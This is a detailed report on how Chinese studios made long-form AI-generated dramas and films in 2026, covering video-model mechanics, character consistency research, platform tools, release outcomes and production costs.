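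The team then breaks the script down into characters, places and props, and designs each one before generating any scenes. Qiu gives the example of a tea house, which will look different in every episode unless the team decides on its appearance and the layout of its tables and chairs in advance. The approved designs go into an asset library, a collection of pictures that the team reuses as references for every shot. Long dramas need large libraries. For example, Xinhua reports that Mango TV built 340 character assets and 285 scene assets for *Beyond Wukong*, a 30-episode AI series.

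The storyboard comes next, and some directors now make it in rough 3D. According to 全天候科技, Chen Youxue types instructions to arrange untextured figures in the 3D program Blender, so he can check positions, camera angles and movements before he generates anything.

Someone then writes a prompt for each shot, often in great detail. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) describes a prompt at Qidian Interactive, a studio in Wuxi, for a struggle over a pocket watch. The prompt divides the scene into shots, starting with a three-second medium shot with a 35mm lens, and names a specific cinema camera. Faces need even more care. Zhao Man, who generates shots at Huiyuan, told 郑维维 that a request for reddened eyes can produce alarming scarlet ones. She used nearly 40 Chinese characters to ask for slight redness, slight moisture and no red glow.

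### How a model generates a clip

A video model turns random noise into a clip. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CaT-Movie*, give a common version of the mathematics. In training, they take a compressed version of a real clip, Z, and mix it with random noise, ε:

Z_t = (1 − t)Z + tε

When t is 0, the result is the clean clip, and when t is 1, it is pure noise. The model learns to predict ε − Z, the direction from the clip towards the noise. To make a new clip, the software starts with pure noise and moves in small steps the other way, with the text prompt and any reference pictures guiding each step.

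The noise is different each time, so the same prompt produces different clips. Chinese studios call this "drawing cards", after the random prizes in mobile games, and call the people who do it "card drawers". In 王韵鸥's *探访杭州AI漫剧“超级工厂”* (2026), Geng Shize, who runs another Hangzhou studio, compares it to opening a blind box.

Clips are short mainly because longer ones take much more computation. To keep a clip coherent, the model normally compares every part of it with every other part, including parts several seconds apart. *CausalCine* (2026) notes that the computation needed to generate all the shots of a video together therefore grows with the square of its length. A 90-minute video is 180 times as long as a 30-second clip, so it would need 180 × 180, or 32,400, times as many comparisons. Researchers can skip some of these comparisons, but the model then has less information for keeping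 distant shots alike.

ByteDance Seed says that Seedance 2.5 can also extend a clip to several minutes while keeping the characters and setting consistent. But each extension is generated separately, using the existing video as a reference, so there is still a join between the two. The company also concedes that complex motion can look physically implausible and that scenes with several interacting subjects are not always stable.

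Clips were even shorter when Gong declared the technical barriers gone. The leading model in April, Seedance 2.0, generated only 4 to 15 seconds at a time, though it could also extend a clip. So his claim could only be about what teams can assemble from short clips.

iQIYI's Nadou Pro lets producers choose among Seedance, Kling, Vidu, Hailuo, Wan and the company's own QiZhi models, according to *iQIYI Launches Nadou Pro, China's First AI Agent*, a company release carried by AAP. Kling belongs to the video app Kuaishou and Wan to Alibaba.

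### Choosing among the attempts

郑维维 tried to generate one ordinary shot, in which a young woman in a watch shop smiles at an elderly couple. In the first version, the software mixed up the characters' faces and put the young woman in the old woman's dress. In the second, she stood outside the shop. In the third, the wife was supposed to be talking, but her mouth stayed shut. Later versions had glare across the faces, fused hands, and a pat on the shoulder instead of the hand. The version that finally worked still needed adjustments, and Zhao said the process had gone fairly smoothly.

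Qiu says an ordinary shot usually takes three to eight attempts, and a demanding one can take dozens. Zhao now needs two or three attempts with the studio's own workflow.

The models have improved very quickly. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's technical report, scores clips from 1 to 5 and counts a 3 as usable:

| Model | Usable motion | Followed the prompt usably | Followed the prompt well (4 or 5) |
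|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 97.6% | 85.0% | 51.2% |
| Kling 3.0 | 82.8% | 58.9% | 21.5% |
| Sora 2 Pro (OpenAI) | 65.1% | 62.5% | 22.5% |
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | 67.1% | 53.6% | 12.1% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 46.9% | 54.3% | 12.3% |

ByteDance ran these tests on its own model. But Seedance 2.0 also came first in April on Arena, a site where people vote between two clips without knowing which model made them. The share of ByteDance's clips with usable motion doubled with the new version, which came out in China in February. This helps explain why Sun and Gong were so confident two months later.

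A usable clip isn't necessarily good enough for a film, though. If a director wants at least a 4 for motion, for following the prompt and for looks, 67%, 51% and 62% of Seedance 2.0's clips meet those respective standards. About 21% would meet all three if the scores were independent. The true rate may be higher, since clips that do well on one score probably tend to do well on the others, but it can't exceed 51%. A clip in a film must also match the shots around it, which lowers the rate again.

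One in five is therefore a reasonable rate for an illustration. Suppose a 90-minute film has a cut every four seconds, which makes 1,350 shots. If one attempt in five is usable, the team must generate about 6,750 clips. The total is the number of shots divided by the success rate:

| Usable attempts | Clips for 1,350 shots | Footage, at four seconds a clip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 27,000 | 30 hours |
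| 1 in 10 | 13,500 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 5 | 6,750 | 7.5 hours |
| 1 in 3 | 4,050 | 4.5 hours |
| 1 in 2 | 2,700 | 3 hours |
| 4 in 5 | about 1,690 | just under 2 hours |

With these invented numbers, a small team could probably cope. Ten people working for 30 days would each have to generate 22 or 23 clips a day if one in five were usable, but 90 a day if only one in twenty were. Small improvements in the tools therefore save the most work when the tools are poor.

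Some shots need many more attempts than the average. If one in five attempts is usable, about 11% of the shots, or 145 of them, would still have no usable version after ten attempts. A director can simplify such a shot or cut around it, but if this happens often, the tools' limits start to determine what the film contains.

Longer clips don't automatically solve the problem. A 28-second clip could contain seven of these shots, but if each has an 80% chance of being right, all seven will be right only 21% of the time. ByteDance Seed's Seedance 2.5 partly addresses this by letting users mark a few seconds of a clip and change only those.

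### Why characters change between clips

Producers use the term "character drift" for an unwanted change in a character's face, clothes or manner. It happens because nothing carries over from one generation to the next unless the team supplies it. A written description such as "a tired man of forty in a grey coat" fits thousands of different faces.

Lu and colleagues measured the effect by having several systems generate 92 stories from real films, each with six to twelve shots and no more than a minute long. An AI judge then checked whether each returning character was still the same person. Two of the systems, HoloCine and MultiShotMaster, generate several shots together. When a character came back within the same generation, 62 to 83% of the checks passed. When the character came back in a later generation, the rates were only 28% and 30%, even if just three to ten seconds had gone by.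 Starting a new generation therefore reduced consistency more than the passing of time did.

The obvious remedy is to give the model a picture of the character, but it matters which picture. If the team always uses the most recent frame, the next clip copies any mistakes in it and adds new ones, rather like a photocopy of a photocopy. *Memento* (2026) describes how the details that identify a person can fade or disappear over a long sequence. A bad start also causes trouble. If the first picture of a character is poor, every later shot has a weak reference, so *GroundShot* (2026) proposes generating shots in order of quality instead of story order. (Film crews also shoot out of order, though usually to save money.)

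Another system in the test, StoryMem, reuses frames from earlier shots, and it passed 63% of its character checks. Some of that consistency came from showing nearly the same picture again, because a reused frame contains the camera angle as well as the face. StoryMem repeated the old framing at 114 of the 674 points where the story called for a new camera position, location or cast.

CaT-Movie, Lu and colleagues' own system, keeps a written record of who is in each shot, what they wear and what they hold, and uses it to find the clearest earlier view of each character. It passed 65% of the character checks, about the same as StoryMem, but carried out 97% of the planned shot changes, compared with StoryMem's 72%. In a separate test on 30 stories, using the most recent views instead of the clearest ones lowered the character score by nine percentage points. Training the system without reference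 pictures cut its score from 58% to 29%.

References help a great deal, but the best system still failed about a third of its character checks in stories of a minute or less. It also showed fewer than half of the scripted changes, such as a new outfit, in the correct shot. A feature film has far more characters returning after far longer gaps.

But these figures are a poor forecast for a finished drama. Lu and colleagues tested fairly small, openly available models and didn't discard failed results and try again, as a studio would. The AI judge also made mistakes, though it agreed reasonably well with human reviewers.

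*EntityBench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used longer material, with 2,491 shots across 140 episodes and up to 50 shots in an episode. Consistency fell sharply as more shots came between a character's appearances. This fits the finding about joins, because a longer gap usually contains more of them. The paper's system, EntityMem, prepares and checks a portrait of every character before it generates any video, much as a studio builds an asset library. EntityMem put the scheduled characters into 97% of shots, against 85% for StoryMem, and raised a score for keeping the same face from 0.23 to 0.41 out of 1.

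The score counts a wrongly drawn character as zero, so much of this gain may come from drawing the character correctly in the first place. EntityMem and StoryMem were essentially tied in another comparison of how well characters matched across shots. EntityMem also did worse than StoryMem on objects, so a portrait library can get a character right and still get props, such as the character's sword, wrong.

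There is less evidence on the commercial models that studios use. *CAST-Bench* (2026) tested Seedance 2.0, Wan 2.7 and Kling 3.0, and all three scored lower when producing several shots than when producing one, with the biggest drop between one shot and two. *Multi-Grid Post-Training for Long-Form Multi-Shot Video Generation* (September 2026) suggests a reason, finding that most generators favour continuous motion over showing every shot in the script. Its method arranges the shots side by side in a grid, so that the model generates them together as one picture.

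Studios rely mainly on reference files and human checking. Seedance 2.0 accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips at a time, and Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images, ten video clips and ten audio clips. *Beyond Wukong* had 625 assets, so a person or a program still has to choose the right ones for each shot. Ren Xu, who heads Mango TV's AI content centre, told Xinhua that the company's tools had largely solved visual consistency. She has an interest in saying so, but her claim doesn't contradict the research, because her team could reject bad clips and correct distorted ones.

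### Moving doors and reverse angles

The layout of a room may also change by mistake, with a door moving to another wall when the camera turns or a table changing sides. Long Tianze, who works on AI at the 3D-design company 群核科技, explained at the September industry meeting that most models generate flat pictures and don't work from a layout of the room. 阿po reports that he thinks viewers may miss such a mistake in a short clip, but in a longer work they see the same room repeatedly.

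His company's tool, LuxReal, addresses this by having the user build a 3D set and fix the positions of plain figures and the camera before generating the realistic video. Qidian's own software has a similar function. Seedance 2.5 also accepts rough 3D scenes as references and can use them to determine where light should come from and where shadows should fall.

Building the set as a 3D model is a sound remedy because a door in the model stays where someone put it. But someone has to build the model, which brings back some of the work that AI was supposed to remove.

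Conversations are harder. Directors usually film them as shot and reverse shot, cutting between one speaker's face and the other's. *Seedance 1.0* (2025) shows that ByteDance could already generate such sequences from a single prompt in June 2025. But in September 2026, Zhou Jiayi of TapNow said that users of AI tools most often had to redo shot and reverse shot, talking faces and subtle acting, and had less trouble with spectacular scenes.

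This is probably because a reverse shot combines most of the weaknesses. It shows the side of the room that the previous shot hid, so the previous shot is little use as a reference. Each speaker has to look in the right direction, react to what the other has just said, and move their lips to match the words. ByteDance's report on Seedance 2.0 lists lip-sync errors in scenes with several speakers among the model's remaining faults. Lu and colleagues found that their AI judge was also least reliable when assessing places where a reverse shot revealed a side not seen before.

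A family drama consists largely of people talking in rooms, while a battle between gods may contain few such exchanges. Gong remarked that existing AI works favoured science fiction and fantasy, and their makers may have chosen these genres partly because the tools handle them better.

### Emotion and performance transfer

The models can generate tears well enough, but they have difficulty carrying the right amount of emotion from one clip to another, so a character may cry in one shot and look calm in the next. Emotion and expression were among Seedance 2.0's strongest categories, scoring 4 out of 5 both for motion and for following the prompt.

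Expressions are harder to carry from shot to shot than costumes. A simple program can keep a character in the same clothes until the script changes them, but it can't do the same with an expression, because a smile may last two seconds and grief half the film. In CaT-Movie, Lu and colleagues therefore leave expressions to the language model that writes the storyboard.

Ren also considers emotion and performance harder to get right than appearance, because AI systems still handle subtext and small changes of feeling poorly. Her team broke long shots into shorter segments, gave precise instructions for the emotion in each, and left the editors to make them flow. This probably makes each segment easier to control, but it also adds joins, where the other faults appear. Short segments are also a poor substitute for a long close-up in which a character slowly changes their mind.

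Performance transfer avoids part of the problem because the actor who drives the generated character can play the whole scene in one go. Even if the team later generates the scene as ten clips, the feeling should carry over more naturally from one to the next.

Performance transfer also lets producers cast for acting ability rather than looks. Jiang Cheng, the producer of the AI feature *Qitan*, used it and advertised for people who could act well but didn't need to be especially good-looking. The result can still be poor, because the model has to reproduce small eye and mouth movements on a different face.

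A production can record actors' voices or have the model generate speech together with the picture. Testers gave Seedance 2.0 an average of 3.7 out of 5 for sound quality in Chinese conversations between several people, but 2.8 for Chinese dialects and accents. A drama with strong regional speech therefore has more reason to record actors.

### Editing and repair

Liu Chi, the director of *Qiri Fusheng*, told 全天候科技 that AI-generated footage still goes through all the traditional stages: editing, colour correction, dubbing, effects, music and the sound mix. AI footage can even add work, because editors also have to fix inconsistent characters and match the look of separate clips. Liu prefers to finish one scene at a time, checking that the characters and their emotions connect, instead of generating a lot of footage and searching it for something usable.

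Geng calls the business labour-intensive and estimates that people do 80% of the work on his studio's AI comic-dramas. His staff look for extra limbs, props that change and characters who suddenly change position in the room. Qiu says the need for checking and retouching has grown, even though his workflow has cut out several intermediate steps.

A long work needs very careful checking. If only 1% of the accepted shots in the illustrative film contained a visible mistake, viewers could notice 13 or 14 mistakes. At the same error rate, about one in four two-minute episodes would contain a mistake.

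### The platforms' production tools

The platforms' own tools mostly help teams manage all this material. Tencent Video's WorkRally covers all of production and now has separate versions for professional film and television and for high-quality animation. Mango TV's Lumecreate combines more than 40 image and video models with over 80 functions. iQIYI says Nadou Pro has nearly 70 AI agents, programs that each do one kind of task, such as writing, directing, design or editing.

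Independent tools work similarly. OiiOii, which has seven agents, splits an uploaded script into episodes, lists the characters, places and props, saves them as reusable assets and generates dozens of storyboard pictures at once. Seko, from the AI company SenseTime, also records each team's spending and how many images and videos it has used.

iQIYI claims that Nadou Pro "resolves" the problem of keeping characters and scenes consistent. That is too strong. Good asset management can make sure that the right portrait goes into every request, but the same outside models still generate many of the clips, with the faults their makers admit. It also leaves iQIYI partly dependent on ByteDance, its competitor for viewers' time.

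The best-documented use of Nadou Pro is on *None Shall Escape*, a psychological thriller made only partly with AI, which came out on iQIYI on 9 June. Its makers used the tool to design concept art, generate shots and enhance live-action footage, according to BriefGlance's *iQIYI's NadouPro AI Platform Cuts Film Production Time by 50%*. Effects work on a large film can involve thousands of shots at different stages of revision and approval. PM Global's *AI-Powered Project Management Helps iQIYI Cut Production Time on New Feature Film* explains that the software tracks them in one place, so the teams can see which are finished.

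iQIYI's own release, *50% More Efficient* (2026), claims a gain of nearly 50% in the efficiency of producing shots. BriefGlance's headline changes this to half the production time for the film. If efficiency means shots per day, a 50% gain cuts the time for those shots by a third and doesn't shorten the writing or the filming. Some of the gain may also come from better project management rather than generated images.

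### Which barriers remain

All this supports Gong's claim if he meant that a skilled team can finish a long drama with AI, because the number of clips is large but manageable and the team can work around the known faults. Qiu takes a similar view, saying that studios now differ little in what they can generate, so success depends on the story.

Software cannot keep a long story consistent on its own, and the claim is wrong if it implies otherwise. Yang Haitao was more accurate in November when he said that works over 20 minutes need a whole production system, and much of that system consists of people checking shots.

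Whether AI-made work can be as good as conventional work depends partly on the standard it has to meet. Yu Zhou, the president of the animation studio Light Chaser, told Xinhua in July that his company had used no AI-generated images in its new *Three Kingdoms* feature because the quality of the tools' output was too inconsistent, though he was open to using them later. Mango TV used the tools in a television series that began the following month. Both decisions may have been sensible, since a mistake that goes unnoticed on a television can be obvious on a cinema screen.

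Making a long drama without performers is also technically possible. Xinhua describes both the images and the performances in *Beyond Wukong* as AI-generated. But Ren says the tools still handle performance badly, so producers who want subtle acting have good reason to hire actors, even if the audience never sees their faces.

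## What has been released, and how much of it AI made

Tencent Video does not appear to have released either the series or the film that Sun described in April. No report shows either work coming out by the end of September, when the third quarter closed, and that was still the case in early December. Other companies did release long AI works in the meantime:

| Work | First shown | Where | Length |
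|---|---|---|---|
| *Qitan: Paper Blade Across the Wasteland* | 23 July | iQIYI | over 60 minutes |
| *Taohuatan Ji* | late July | Anhui Satellite TV | a mid-length series |
| *Soul Ferry: Butterfly Dream* and *Heavenly Maiden's Dream* | 22 August | iQIYI | over 60 minutes each |
| *Beyond Wukong* | 31 August | Mango TV and Hunan Satellite TV | 10 episodes of about 40 minutes by 9 November |
| *Sanxingdui: Future Past* | 23 October | cinemas | a feature film |

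### What became of Tencent's series and film

The accounts of Sun's speech, including 新浪网's, don't name either work, so both are hard to trace. It seems unlikely that Tencent released one of them under a title that nobody connected with the speech, because a company that had just released a full AI series before its rivals would want people to know.

By June, Tencent Video was talking mostly about using AI to help with ordinary, filmed productions. At the Shanghai event, its chief content officer, Wang Juan, described small teams of AI specialists who followed each project, a standard workflow, and six main uses for the technology, such as planning shots in advance, creating digital creatures and compositing scenes (龚卫锋, 2026, *凭什么让观众留下来看长剧？*). 龚卫锋 summarises the approach as AI doing the dirty and tiring work so that creators can concentrate on ideas.

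Tencent Video still planned more than Sun had promised in Chengdu. 陆娜 wrote on 29 August that the company had told industry events it would launch a range of long AI works in the third quarter, including continuing series, seasonal shows and web feature films. But with a month of the quarter left, 陆娜 named none of the titles and gave no release dates.

The best evidence from after the deadline is Zhang and Bai's *How AI is rewriting China's TV playbook* (2026), written for the news agency Xinhua on 9 November. They call *Beyond Wukong* China's first AI-generated long-form drama and mention Tencent Video only for its production tool, WorkRally. In an article on this exact subject, they would probably have mentioned a Tencent series of ten or more episodes if one had been released. Their omission isn't proof, but together with the lack of any announcement, it makes a release very unlikely.

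Tencent could have missed the date for several ordinary reasons. Sun had called his forecast optimistic. Better video models came out over the summer, and Tencent's teams may have redone their early footage, as Bona did on *Sanxingdui*. The works may also have been waiting for approval, or Tencent may have decided that they weren't good enough. The last explanation would matter most for the argument about the tools, but no public evidence favors it over the others.

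In April it was unclear whether Sun had a finished drama or only works in production. Because of the delay, it now looks more likely that both works were unfinished. If one had been finished, Tencent would have held it back for more than seven months, at a time when being first would have brought a lot of publicity, though Chinese platforms do sometimes hold finished shows for that long.

### iQIYI's web feature films

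*Qitan* is a supernatural adventure about Bai Xiaoman, a master of paper magic who has lost all memory and sets out to recover it with a half-man, half-paper companion. iQIYI made it with DaMeng Innovation, which 陆娜 describes as an AI company with a background in film and television. TechNode's *iQIYI launches China's first licensed AIGC online story film* (2026) puts the team at more than 20 people, just above the top of Sun's range for a creative squad.

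DaMeng started planning the film in November 2025 and spent four months producing it, starting in February. So the film was roughly half finished when Gong said the technical barriers were gone. He probably knew how production was going, which may have made him more confident than the short films he cited justified.

Twenty people working on *Qitan* for four months would be about 350 person-weeks, or nearly six for each minute of film. Liu Chi's animated *Qiri Fusheng* took less than one person-week a minute. The comparison is rough because some of DaMeng's people may have worked on *Qitan* for only part of that time, and because flaws are less noticeable in animation than in realistic images. But it suggests that a small team can still put a lot of work into an AI film.

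The four months also don't include all of the work. The team had already built up its asset library, and it has designed more than 200 monsters based on classical collections of strange tales, each with a detailed biography. It plans to reuse this material because *Qitan* is the first part of a trilogy. The second film should be quicker to make, and its schedule will be a better guide to how long such a film takes once a studio has its assets.

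The film topped iQIYI's charts for rising titles and film searches, and it trended on Douyin and on Kuaishou, another short-video app. These rankings don't show how many people watched it, and two of them are iQIYI's own. A producer making his own AI feature told 陆娜 that *Qitan* had in effect replaced many traditional web feature films, but one film released about a month earlier is weak evidence for that.

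The marketing may help explain why many viewers took the characters for real actors. DaMeng promotes Bai Xiaoman as a virtual idol, with "interviews" and behind-the-scenes clips like those made for human stars. A viewer who had seen a clip of the lead relaxing on set would have had some reason to think the actors were real. So the mistake is weaker evidence of the images' quality than it first appears, although other commenters knew they were watching AI and were amazed by it.

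*Qitan* wasn't quite the first of its kind, either. *首部AI网络故事片《奇谭：纸刃渡荒墟》定档，7月23日共赴“隐市”冒险* (曹, 2026) calls it the first AI web feature film in its headline. TechNode reports iQIYI's narrower claim that it was the first to receive a distribution licence and go online. The licence matters because Tencent Video had carried *Tai Sui* the year before.

A month later iQIYI released the two *Soul Ferry* films (some English reports call the series *Ferry Man*). They are prequels about how the three heroes of the original series met. In *Butterfly Dream*, a wandering monk and a shepherd enter a valley of butterflies out of kindness and get caught up in its secrets. In *Heavenly Maiden's Dream*, the same pair try to rescue a goddess. A third film, *Princess's Dream*, was to follow.

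People did much more of the work on these films than the "AIGC" label suggests. According to 中华网's *AIGC网络故事片再上新！爱奇艺《灵魂摆渡》“浮生梦”系列电影8月22日播出* (2026), which reads like publicity material, the films had a human writer, director, producer and artistic director. The three original actors, Yu Yi, Liu Zhiyang and Xiao Yin, licensed their faces and recorded the voices, and the team used motion transfer to complete the performances. 中华网 doesn't say whether the movements came from the same three actors or from stand-ins. AI also gave the characters younger faces and more athletic bodies than the actors have now, which was the main artistic reason for using it.

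The audience figures for *Butterfly Dream* are better than *Qitan*'s. Yunhe, a data company independent of iQIYI, ranked it first by market share over its opening weekend. 陆娜 adds that the most common question in the on-screen comments was when the third film would come out. These comments came only from people who were watching, so they are little evidence about those who stayed away. But they are a good sign for a film of more than an hour, because viewers who found it a chore would be unlikely to ask for another.

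### Two AI series on television

Anhui Satellite TV started showing the AI series *Taohuatan Ji* ("The Story of Peach Blossom Pool") about a month before the premiere of *Beyond Wukong*, which is usually called the first AI-generated long-form drama on Chinese satellite television. *国内首部！全程使用AIGC技术 安徽卫视开播AI电视剧* (明, 2026) calls *Taohuatan Ji* the country's first mid-length costume drama about traditional crafts and customs to use AI throughout. Both claims depend on narrow categories, and *Beyond Wukong* is a first only because its episodes and planned run count as long-form.

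The Anhui series showed the words "made by AI" and "AIGC director" on screen throughout, so viewers knew it was not live action. Opinion split quickly, with some viewers approving of trying a new technology and quite a few thinking the series lacked the feel of real people. There are no figures for either group. The overall reaction was cooler than the one to *Qitan*, whose viewers often didn't know that AI had made it.

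*Beyond Wukong*, a much bigger series, follows Sun Xiaosheng, a young monkey born from a stone, who investigates why the elders of his mountain have turned to stone and then joins a monk on a new journey to the west. Zhang and Bai say that the series adapts an old sequel to *Journey to the West*, while Yicai Global's *China's First AI-Generated Long Drama Makes Prime-Time TV Debut* says that it tells an original story. The series and the sequel have the same Chinese title, so it seems to be an adaptation, though the writers may have changed a lot.

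Reports also give different episode totals, mostly because they count different things. Mango TV planned a first season of 30 episodes. The opening chapter, *Flower and Fruit Mountain*, has five. By 9 November the platform had released ten episodes and scheduled the other twenty for this winter.

Ten episodes of *Beyond Wukong* total about 400 minutes, more than six times the length of *Qitan* if that film runs only a little over an hour. The complete season would last 20 hours. This makes the series the best evidence that AI can produce full-length television.

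TechNode's *China’s first AIGC long-form drama debuts on Mango TV and Hunan TV* (2026) reports that production, official review and broadcast of Mango TV's series all run in parallel, so the makers can change later episodes in response to regulators and viewers. This is unusual for a broadcaster, though micro-drama teams work the same way. AI suits this approach because nobody has to call back a cast or rebuild a set to change an episode. The parallel schedule also explains why only ten episodes appeared in the first ten weeks. Chinese satellite channels often show two episodes of a drama a night, so a finished series of 30 could have ended by mid-September.

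Zhang and Bai write that a 30-episode drama with a live-action look can be made with AI in "just months". They may be right, but *Beyond Wukong* won't be proof of it until the last twenty episodes are out and look as good as the first ten.

The series had respectable ratings on its first day, averaging 0.27% and peaking at 0.33%, according to Huan.TV data reported by Yicai Global. Those figures placed it among that day's top three prime-time dramas on satellite channels. Hunan Satellite TV said it ranked first among provincial channels in its time slot. The two rankings could both be true, because a drama on a national channel or in a slightly different slot may have done better.

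These numbers are small partly because satellite dramas compete with many other channels and with streaming. The period drama *Zhujue*, one of Tencent Video's biggest shows of the past year, peaked at 4.615% on television, about 14 times as high. 龚卫锋's figure for *Zhujue* comes from a different ratings system, so the true gap could be much larger or smaller. *Beyond Wukong* did well for its slot but was nowhere near a national hit.

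A first-day rating also measures curiosity, and *Beyond Wukong* had the attraction of being new, as well as one of the most famous stories in China, a popular channel and a prime-time slot. The number of people still watching by the fifth or tenth episode would be a better test, but ten weeks after the premiere, Zhang and Bai still cited only the first-day ranking. They also quote the more enthusiastic Yang Weiran, deputy head of the art committee at Xiaoxiang Pictures, who thinks the series has shown that long AI works are commercially viable on mainstream screens. He points to its ratings, online discussion and investors' reaction, all of which could owe as much to novelty as to the drama itself.

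### *Sanxingdui* in cinemas

*Sanxingdui: Future Past* is a science-fiction film named after an archaeological site in Sichuan that is famous for its bronze masks. An AI system has caused a global catastrophe, and an archaeologist finds that inscriptions on the bronzes may hold the key to stopping it. (It was a bold choice of villain for this particular film.)

Few people went to see the film. It had taken 1.79 million yuan by 9 November, after 18 days. At about 40 yuan a ticket, that would be around 45,000 people nationwide.

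Zhang and Bai report a kinder professional opinion. Chen Xuguang, who directs Peking University's Institute of Film, Television and Theater, praised the film's grand visuals, impact and imagination. He thought the performances lacked subtlety, which is consistent with viewers' complaints about lip movements. He added that the film deserved credit as a pioneer however much it earned, which is a fair point about its place in history.

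The receptions of *Soul Ferry* and *Sanxingdui* are hard to compare directly, although both came from established companies within about two months of each other. *Soul Ferry* was received far better, but people could watch it at home on a service they already paid for, whereas they had to travel and buy a ticket to see *Sanxingdui*. *Sanxingdui* also had almost no time for publicity. A film can be good enough to watch at home without being worth a trip to the cinema, and this is as true of films shot with cameras.

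The name didn't make it a success either. Sanxingdui is a household name in China, but *Soul Ferry* fans were attached to particular characters, played by particular actors. If Guo is right that AI films should begin with familiar material, he probably needs familiar characters, and a well-known name alone may not help much.

### How much "fully AI-produced" covers

*Qitan*, the *Soul Ferry* films and *Beyond Wukong* all seem to meet the companies' definition of "fully AI-produced", which covers only the images. Most people will take the phrase to mean something else, and the works differ greatly in what people still did themselves.

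陆娜 describes *Qitan* as made by AI through the whole process, yet its producer advertised for people who could act and used performance transfer. TechNode's list of the production stages mentions only "AI-assisted image transfer", which may refer to the same thing. Yicai Global reports that *Beyond Wukong* uses no human actors, but neither Yicai Global nor Zhang and Bai say who supplied the voices.

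The *Soul Ferry* films depend on real people's faces and voices. A viewer who has followed Yu Yi's character for ten years sees a younger version of the actor's face and hears his actual voice. The result is closer to an animated film whose characters look like the famous actors voicing them than to a performance by AI.

People made the important decisions on every work whose production is documented. Ren Xu of Mango TV, whose series has the strongest claim to be free of actors, said, "Humans lead. AI executes." Her directors, writers and artists stayed involved throughout. The "AIGC director" credited on *Taohuatan Ji* was presumably a person too, since Ren's company also uses "AI director" as a job title.

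"Fully AI-produced" therefore correctly indicates that AI replaced the camera, but it is misleading about nearly everything else. A more useful description would state who wrote the work, who acted in it and whose voices it uses, as the *Soul Ferry* publicity did. We can't tell from Sun's phrase about using AI for the whole process whether Tencent's two works involve actors.

The films with the most human performance in them got the warmest reception. Five or six works are far too few to prove that actors made the difference, particularly as *Soul Ferry* also had loyal fans, but the pattern fits Li Bin and Song Fangjin's criticism of AI acting. Gong's forecast that younger viewers will accept dramas without performers will come true only if a work like *Beyond Wukong* can hold its audience for a whole season.

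None of these features came from a lone amateur. Changxin has made television for many years, Bona is a major film company, Mango TV belongs to a broadcasting group, and even DaMeng has people with film experience. So far this supports Li Zhichao and Guo, who think longer works favour trained filmmakers.

Gong could reply that it is too early to tell. Outsiders have less money and find it harder to get a long project approved, so they would release one later even if they were just as good. 陆娜 reports that two creators who had a hit in April with the short *Paper Phone* are now developing an AI feature. She also reports that Chen Xiaoyu, who won prizes for a live-action film, is preparing an AI animation about a robot crossing South America alone. He says that using AI is like giving a first-time director a crew with an unlimited budget. If the newcomers' film turns out as well as Chen's,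 Gong will have a much better case.

### Long AI films from abroad

Filmmakers elsewhere had already passed Sun's 90 minutes. *Hell Grind*, which runs for 95 minutes, screened at Cannes in May, two months before *Qitan* came out. According to 陆娜, *Hell Grind*'s makers used Chinese AI models. That makes it harder to blame Tencent's delay on the tools, because a team with access to similar ones had finished a film of the same length within weeks of Sun's speech. Tencent may have been aiming for a higher standard.

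*Odysseus: The Fall*, from the independent studio Fountain0, is longer still at 135 minutes, and the studio describes it as 100% AI-generated. 陆娜 doesn't explain what that figure covers. If it includes the voices and acting, the film is more completely AI-made than *Soul Ferry*. She also gives no audience figures or reviews for either of the films from outside China. These films show that long AI films can be finished there too, often by much smaller companies than Tencent, but they aren't evidence that many people want to watch them.

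For *Soul Ferry*, Changxin used AI to bring back stars whom viewers already loved. The studio Particle6 hopes instead to make a star of Tilly Norwood, a generated character whom it promotes as an actress. In July, it announced a British comedy-drama starring her, called *Misaligned*. IBM's *AI actor Tilly Norwood is getting a feature film* (2026) describes the setting as a surreal digital world in the cloud. DaMeng is trying something similar with Bai Xiaoman, though it made the film first.

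### The April forecasts against the record

Sun forecast that his company would release a series and a film in the third quarter, but neither came out then. He had hedged the forecast, so the miss is forgivable, but the company should expect people to doubt the next date it gives.

His forecast for the industry was much more accurate. He had said that the year from late 2025 would be the critical window for long AI dramas, and before the third quarter ended, viewers in China could watch three new AI feature films and an AI series with 40-minute episodes, all made by other companies.

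Gong's forecasts have proved more accurate, partly because they were vaguer. In June he expected a few long works over the summer, and iQIYI itself released three. He also thought that batches might follow in the fourth quarter. By late August, ten films from a programme that iQIYI runs with Peter Pau had gone into production, and the company had shown a trailer for *Poison Blade Angel*, an AI feature from one of its in-house studios. But this does not show that the films were released on that schedule, and the one prominent AI film to reach cinemas in October came from another company and flopped.

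The releases show that a team can finish a long AI drama, but not yet that the result can match live action. They therefore support only the weaker reading of Gong's claim about the technical barriers.

The autumn hit has not arrived. *Soul Ferry* came closest, but it was a summer release with an existing fan base. A week after it came out, 陆娜 wrote that the first real feature-length AI hit might still be on its way, so she evidently didn't count *Soul Ferry* as one. After the premiere of *Beyond Wukong*, Zhang Yi, the chief executive of the research firm iiMedia, told Yicai Global that hits would take time because people and AI still had to learn to work together better and the whole video market had to recover first.

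## What AI dramas cost and what they earn

A drama that isn't a hit can still make money if it cost little enough, so the platforms' case for AI dramas depends on budgets as much as on ratings. Li Dongshen, the director of *Beyond Wukong*, says it costs about 900,000 yuan per 40-minute episode, according to IT时报's *一部AI剧带飞芒果超媒，两天涨40%，《后西游记》凭什么？* (2026). That is about 22,500 yuan a minute, or 27 million yuan for the planned 30 episodes. Mango TV had released at most five episodes when he gave the figure, so the final cost could differ.

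### The comparison behind "one-tenth"

Ren Xu of Mango TV told Zhang and Bai that the series cost about one-eighth to one-tenth as much as a live-action drama of the same genre at S level, the industry's grade for top-tier shows. But Cai Huaijun, the chairman of Mango TV's parent company, told the newspaper 21世纪经济报道 (2026) that it cost one-eighth to one-tenth as much as leading costume dramas at S+, a grade higher. For S-level dramas, he said only that it cost a fraction as much.

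Cai's version implies that an S+ costume drama costs 7.2 to 9 million yuan an episode, or 216 to 270 million for thirty. That is believable, since Gong said in September that a film or series costs at least tens of millions of yuan and can cost several hundred million, according to Yicai Global's *China's iQIYI Bets on AI, Decentralized Ecosystem to Drive Growth*. But 27 million is already within that range, so AI probably saves a lot on a fantasy epic full of battles and much less on a modest family drama, which is also the kind of story the tools handle worst.

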